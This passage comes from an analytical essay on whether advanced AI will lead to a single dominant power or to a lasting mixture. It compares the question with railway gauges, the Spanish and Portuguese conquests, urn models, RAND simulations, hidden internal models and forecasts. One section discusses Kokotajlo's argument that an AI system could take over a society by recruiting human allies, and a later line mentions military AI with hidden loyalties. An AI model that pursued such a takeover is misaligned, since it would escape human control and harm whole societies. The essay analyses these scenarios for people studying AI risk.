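In the standard version of the simulation, each gauge won about half of the runs that ended with one winner. Tiny changes could decide the result. In one run, a slight shift in tastes led a single railway to choose the narrow gauge, which changed the final map from a mixture with a broad-gauge majority to narrow gauge everywhere. When railways benefited only from matching their neighbours, runs ended with about three separate networks on average, although 90 percent of neighbouring lines still matched.

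In the model, a mixture can also last even if everyone would gain by ending it. Each railway gains 0.08 points for every other line in its network, and conversion costs 10 points. Suppose a railway on the border belongs to a network of 81 lines, next to one of 160, and has equal numbers of neighbours in each. If it converts alone, it will share a network with 160 other lines instead of 80 and gain 80 × 0.08 = 6.4 points, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't convert. If all 81 convert together, each gains about 160 × 0.08 = 12.8 points, which is more than the cost.

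In 1886, 14 railways in the southern United States agreed to change gauge together. North America had nine separate gauge regions in the 1860s and a common standard twenty years later. The Netherlands converted in the 1850s, while its network was still small, because it was losing trade to Belgium. Spain and Russia exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks were large, and by then conversion was very expensive, at an estimated 5 billion dollars for Spain.

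Australia's colonies failed to agree on a common railway gauge. Adopting one would have cost at most £20,000 in 1853 and £12.1 million by 1913, when their governments were still arguing over who should pay. Common ownership has solved this kind of problem more often than negotiation has, so a mixture of standards may depend on divided ownership. Britain's railways, for example, kept using tiny, inefficient coal wagons until the state took over both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, according to research that Puffert cites.

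### Conquest by small forces

In all these cases the winner was a technology or a form of organisation. Kokotajlo looked instead for actors who had won, and found three within a few decades of each other. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, argues that a small group can conquer a much larger society with only slightly better technology and strategy.

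Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting, although the Spanish took another 40 years to gain full control. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, and he seized major ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon.

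Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons could have conquered the Aztec Empire. He thinks the invaders' experience of conquest and diplomacy made the difference. If he is right, an AI system might take over without miraculous technology, by recruiting people to fight other people.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that Kokotajlo had left out disease, the main cause. He argued that smallpox and other infections killed a huge part of the American population. In most of Africa, where people had immunity, Europeans failed to conquer until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that the invaders would still have been hopelessly outnumbered after a 90 percent fall in population, and that Afonso won without any epidemic. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than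 90 percent.

The timing suggests that disease mattered more in Peru than in Mexico. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir around 1526, and the resulting civil war had just ended when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found allies before the epidemic struck. Kokotajlo at first added the condition "in times of chaos and disruption" to his conclusion, then removed it after reading three histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion had not changed.

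Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for the argument. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish were roughly 1 percent of the army. It was largely a war between Mexican peoples, in which the Spanish ended up in control and then broke their treaties. This supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, but "a small force conquered an empire" is a misleading summary. To succeed the same way, an AI would need a similarly divided society and people who expected to gain by helping it.

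Kokotajlo also denies that he chose only successes, noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, kept the Spanish out of most of their land for almost three centuries. A centralised empire may be easier to take over than a divided people, because the conqueror can use its existing chain of command. Even Afonso fell short of his aim, because his attack on Aden failed in 1513 and Asian merchants could still send spices to Europe through the Red Sea.

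### How far the comparisons reach

| Case | What became dominant | How long it took | Largest share | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | A way of producing food | About 11,500 years | 99 percent of people by 1500 | Foragers on much of the world's land |
| Nation-state | An institutional form | About 200 years | Over 95 percent of independent states | A few absolute monarchies, and nearly 200 separate states |
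| British industry | A technology, and for a time a few countries | About a century | 9 percent of world output for Britain | Rival industrial powers |
| Rich market economies | Markets, but no single version of them | Over 60 years so far | No clear winner | Different systems of pay, training and finance |
| Railway gauge | A technical standard | About 170 years | 58 percent of track | Regional gauges |
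| Mexico and Peru | An actor, Spain | 2 and 40 years | Nearly all of each empire | Unconquered peoples at the edges |
| Indian Ocean ports | An actor, Portugal | About 10 years | Several major ports | Asian trade through the Red Sea |

No actor in the first five rows came to dominate the world, but five cases prove very little. Even if 45 percent of such transitions produced a dominant actor, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding none in five. The cases are also not independent, since industrial countries built most of the railways and ruled the empires that later broke up into nation-states.

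Historians also choose their cases after they know the result. They rarely write about a new crop or form of government that spread across a small area and then disappeared, so the famous transitions make success look more common than it was. The bias works differently for actors such as countries. If one country had conquered the world in 1850, nobody would now be comparing the shares of rival industrial powers, so these comparisons may understate how likely one actor is to dominate.

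All of this happened at human speed, with people doing the inventing, copying, fighting and governing. Speeding up every part of the process equally would not change the shares. If everything in the nineteenth century had happened ten times as fast, Britain would have reached the same 9 percent in a tenth of the time. AI would produce a different result if it sped up some parts much more than others, for example if the leader's research took weeks while its rivals still needed years to build factories or form an alliance. No earlier transition had such a gap between the speed of invention and the speed of everything else.

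## What observations would tell the two possibilities apart

Earlier transitions can't show how the transition to advanced AI will end, so the evidence has to come from AI itself while the outcome is still open. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. These shares show a mixture today, but they don't rule out a future monopoly, which would also look like a mixture in its early years.

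### Why today's shares are weak evidence

In the urn models, β measures how strongly an option's popularity attracts new adopters. Suppose 60 percent of adopters use A, 40 percent use B, and the two are equally good. If β is 1, the next adopter picks A with probability 60 percent, and both options will keep a share permanently. If β is 1.2, that probability is only slightly higher, at 61.9 percent, yet one option will eventually take practically everything.

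Telling these cases apart requires counting many adoptions. After n adoptions, the standard error of the measured proportion is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). The 1.9-point difference equals two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck, when n is about 2,600. Even distinguishing β = 2 from β = 1 takes about 110 observations. Only a handful of companies train leading AI models, so there are far fewer important decisions to count.

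The calculation also assumes that the shares stay at 60:40. If β is 1.2 in a market that starts with 100 adopters, A's share would typically reach 68 percent after 2,600 more people adopt. But A's share would also reach at least 68 percent by then in about one run in twenty if β is 1, purely by chance.

The test needs fewer observations as the lead grows. At a 90:10 split, about 330 would be enough to distinguish the two values of β, but by then the leader would be much harder to catch up with.

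A long period with the same leader is also weak evidence that one outcome will dominate. In the results that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review, the lead eventually stops changing hands whenever β is above 0.5, but the shares still end up equal if β is below 1. A rival that keeps finding customers may still lose, because the eventual loser in a monopoly can gain a very large number of adopters first. Gottfried and Grosskinsky add that researchers can barely measure the strength of feedback in real systems.

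Strong resistance to a leader would be easier to detect. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) contrasts Pólya's urn with Friedman's, where drawing one colour adds a ball of the other, which restores balance. At 60:40, the leading colour gains only 40 percent of the new balls in Friedman's urn, compared with 60 percent in Pólya's, and about 24 draws are enough to notice the difference.

Early evidence also can't show which outcome will follow in RAND's model of two blocs. Sytsma's four illustrative cases all begin with the same six-month head start and follow the same path while it lasts. The gap later closes in one case, lasts but stays limited in another, and becomes enormous in the other two.

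### Whether a lead makes itself grow

RAND therefore advises governments to watch the strength of feedback, meaning how much being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, instead of capability milestones. A milestone, such as building AGI first, shows only that somebody is ahead.

Suppose a leader is 5 months ahead and, a year later, 6.5 months ahead. Each of the rules below would produce that increase.

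| What happens to the lead each year | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It grows by 1.5 months | 5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| It grows by 30 percent | 5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 18.6 |
| Outside advantages add 2.5 months and copying removes 20 percent | 5 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

The lead is self-reinforcing only in the middle row. In the bottom row it never exceeds 12.5 months. After two years the three leads still differ by less than a month, a smaller gap than the one between current estimates of how far open models lag.

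Sudden disturbances are more informative. Suppose an accident adds five months to the lead. After three years, those extra five months will have grown to 11 if leads grow by 30 percent a year, but shrunk to 2.6 if copying removes 20 percent a year. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. If the company soon regains its position, that would suggest small leads and delays fade. One case would be weak evidence, though, because Anthropic chose when to delay and may have picked a time when it would lose little.

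Measuring a lead in months as well as ability is important because accelerating progress widens the gap in ability even when the lead in months stays the same. A lead that also grows in months is much stronger evidence of lasting dominance.

RAND suggests tracking how quickly AI use expands, how much income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from deployment. How quickly gaps open is another clue, because they opened faster in RAND's simulations when AI improved itself.

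### What to watch for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Would favour one winner | Would favour a mixture | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research feedback | One laboratory's internal models pull away in months as well as ability | Rivals' research speeds up just as much | Faster progress, no visible runaway lead |
| Reinvestment | One actor uses its AI income to get a rising share of the world's chips | Several actors' computing power grows at similar rates | Two companies may be gaining share; US far ahead of China |
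| Diffusion | Followers with enough chips still fall further behind | Followers' lag stays level or shrinks, even against unreleased models | Public lag fairly steady; private lag unknown |
| Balancing | Rivals join the leader or discover its progress too late | Rivals unite, or can credibly disable the leader's projects | Rivalry, but no clear policy of deterrence |
| Selection | Competing powers all adopt the same practices | Large differences survive decades of strong competition | AI models write alike; little evidence about values |
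| Lock-in | AI loyal to one actor controls the army and police | Enforceable treaties or strong defences protect several powers | Alignment not yet reliable enough for permanent control |

The selection row concerns a single way of life, which several independent powers could share, so it could point to one winner while every other row points to a mixture.

The evidence on reinvestment and the evidence on diffusion point to different outcomes, because models spread much faster than chips. The diffusion evidence matters more if AI is important mainly as a product that people can copy, and the reinvestment evidence matters more if AI is important mainly as a workforce.

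Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic, give the most recent assessment of research feedback in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the return to research effort, in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

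Crossing the threshold would make a runaway lead possible, but several laboratories could cross it within months of one another. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This is useful evidence about the speed of automation, but it would be evidence about which laboratory will win only if other laboratories published the same measure.

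### The gap between public and internal models

Most estimates of how closely followers trail the leading laboratories compare models that the public can use. In November 2026 Axios reported that the leading laboratories have much better models that they have not released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

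The real lead equals the public lead, plus the progress the leader holds back, minus the progress the follower holds back. The table shows how many months the real and public leads can differ by.

| Public lead | Leader holds back | Follower holds back | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 (the follower is ahead) |

Secrecy can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose the real lead grows from 6 months to 12 over a year, the follower releases everything, and the leader goes from holding back 2 months of progress to holding back 9. The public lead falls from 4 months to 3, so outsiders would conclude that the follower was catching up even though the real lead had doubled.

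Laboratories may well withhold more of their models as AI becomes better at research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But of the 20 who clearly answered a question about releasing such models, only half expected companies to keep them internal, while 20 percent expected public release and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances.

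Twelve interviewees mentioned that releasing a model would help competitors, and ten that serving customers uses computing power that could go to research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Ten mentioned the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors, which favors release. One expected companies to compromise by keeping their strongest model and selling cheaper ones trained on its answers. The public lead would then depend largely on how good a model each company chose to sell. These views may not be typical, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part.

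Chan and colleagues propose that laboratories send standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. Existing mandatory rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures to report. The new reports could include AI's share of research contributions, the pace of efficiency improvements, and how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Researchers need this spending breakdown to estimate r. Auditors could also test models before a laboratory uses them internally, or work inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

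To measure the gap between companies, auditors would have to give the same unpublished tests to every laboratory's best internal model at about the same time. They could then report how many months apart the models are without revealing how they work. But a company might hide its strongest model, and an American programme would not cover unreleased Chinese ones. Publishing a very large lead could also tempt rivals to attack before it grew further, so governments might want to see the figure first.

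### Surveys and forecasts

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mainly from CFR's members and partner institutions. It asked how concentrated or diffused frontier AI capabilities would be by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from two or three actors capable of building frontier systems to dozens.

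In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46 percent of respondents put the slider on the concentrated side and 54 percent on the diffused side, with only 10 percent near the middle. They suggest that the first group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier models cheap.

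The small majority for diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57 percent of the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64. The sample was 84 percent North American, and only 39 percent rated their knowledge of AI technology as 4 or 5 out of 5.

The slider is a poor measure of dominance because its most concentrated setting still has two or three capable actors. Another survey question was a better measure. Its options were American dominance, Chinese dominance, two kinds of US–China duopoly, and "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors at or near the frontier. But it was still about the ability to build AI, and an actor can build excellent AI without controlling others.

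Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked about dominance directly. The table combines Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) and a question by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*

| Question | When | Forecasters | Typical forecast |
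|---|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI result in a singleton, as opposed to a multipolar world? | Early 2025 | 54 | 50 percent |
| The same | November 2025 | 59 | 33 percent |
| Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy? | February 2025 | 54 | 7 percent |
| The same | July 2025 | 58 | 3 percent |
| How many frontier AI laboratories will there be at the end of 2025? | December 2024 | 27 | 5.2 |
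| The same | Late 2025 | 67 | 6 |

The forecasters apparently thought that any singleton would probably not be a company. They could also have expected a company to become dominant more than five years after AGI. A related question by will_aldred (2024), on whether an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI, stood at 6 percent in November 2025.

The singleton forecast deserves little weight. In early 2025 the middle half of the answers ranged from 17 to 74 percent, and the group is so small that the result can shift a lot when a few people change their minds. Metaculus also doesn't plan to settle the question until 2050, so forecasters will get no feedback for decades.

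On another, nearer-term Metaculus question, 33 forecasters gave about a 59 percent chance that at least two new laboratories would become leading ones within two years of their founding, before 2030. New entrants would be good evidence against a closed market, but they wouldn't show that power was becoming more equal. The new laboratories might depend on the same few chip owners, or the older ones might have stronger unreleased models.

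Experts have also recently underestimated the pace of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though a commenter pointed out that this meant solving only five of the test's 15 problems. The experts' error doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate concentration, because faster progress can help followers as well as leaders.

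### Results that would count against each view

A laboratory might automate nearly all of its research and keep its methods secret for several years, yet outside tests might find that its rivals' best internal models had fallen no further behind. This would be hard to reconcile with the expectation that research feedback will produce one winner, especially if the rivals had fewer chips.

It would count against a mixture if the leader's advantage, measured in months, kept growing faster as it got larger, even though rivals had also automated their research and had enough chips. That would show that copying was too weak to stop the gap from widening. Other countries could still restore the balance by uniting against the leader. If they sided with the leader instead, the case for a mixture would rest mainly on nuclear deterrence and the leader's own restraint.

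Many striking events would fit both possibilities, such as much faster progress in every laboratory or one company leading for five years. More than 65 percent of CFR's respondents said that a major open-source release matching frontier models would make AI capabilities more diffuse. Such a release would be weaker evidence of diffusion if it matched only the models that the leaders had chosen to sell, since they might have better ones they hadn't released.

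More than 60 percent of respondents said that a government takeover of a leading laboratory would concentrate capabilities. A takeover would certainly concentrate them within that government's country, but it might also lead other governments to pool their resources.

### Signs that would come too late

Shares of world output are among the slowest indicators. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, the leader's share rose by 7 percentage points in the first 50 years and by 12 in the last nine. A rival that waited for a large change in GDP would see it only when the leader was already growing much faster than everyone else.

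Some evidence that one outcome will dominate would come too late to act on, such as proof that one country could destroy all its rivals' nuclear weapons, or the discovery that a country's robot army obeyed one person. Useful warnings would have to come earlier, for example from chip purchases, tests of internal AI models, or inspections of military AI for hidden loyalties.

RAND warns that waiting for certainty is itself a strategic choice, and that the harm from delay grows at an increasing rate. As a rough comparison, in its simulations of self-reinforcing technology, strong denial of chips prevented a 100-fold income gap in about 25 percent of cases if the follower acted early, but in only 12 percent if it acted late.

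Suppose the follower would lose 100 by falling so far behind and 5 by using strong denial. If p is the chance that the leader is on its way to dominance, acting early is worth 25p − 5 on average. Waiting for proof avoids the loss from a false alarm and is worth p × (12 − 5), or 7p. Acting early is better if p is above about 28 percent. If the loss from denial is 10, perhaps because it provokes the leader into racing harder, the threshold rises to about 43 percent.
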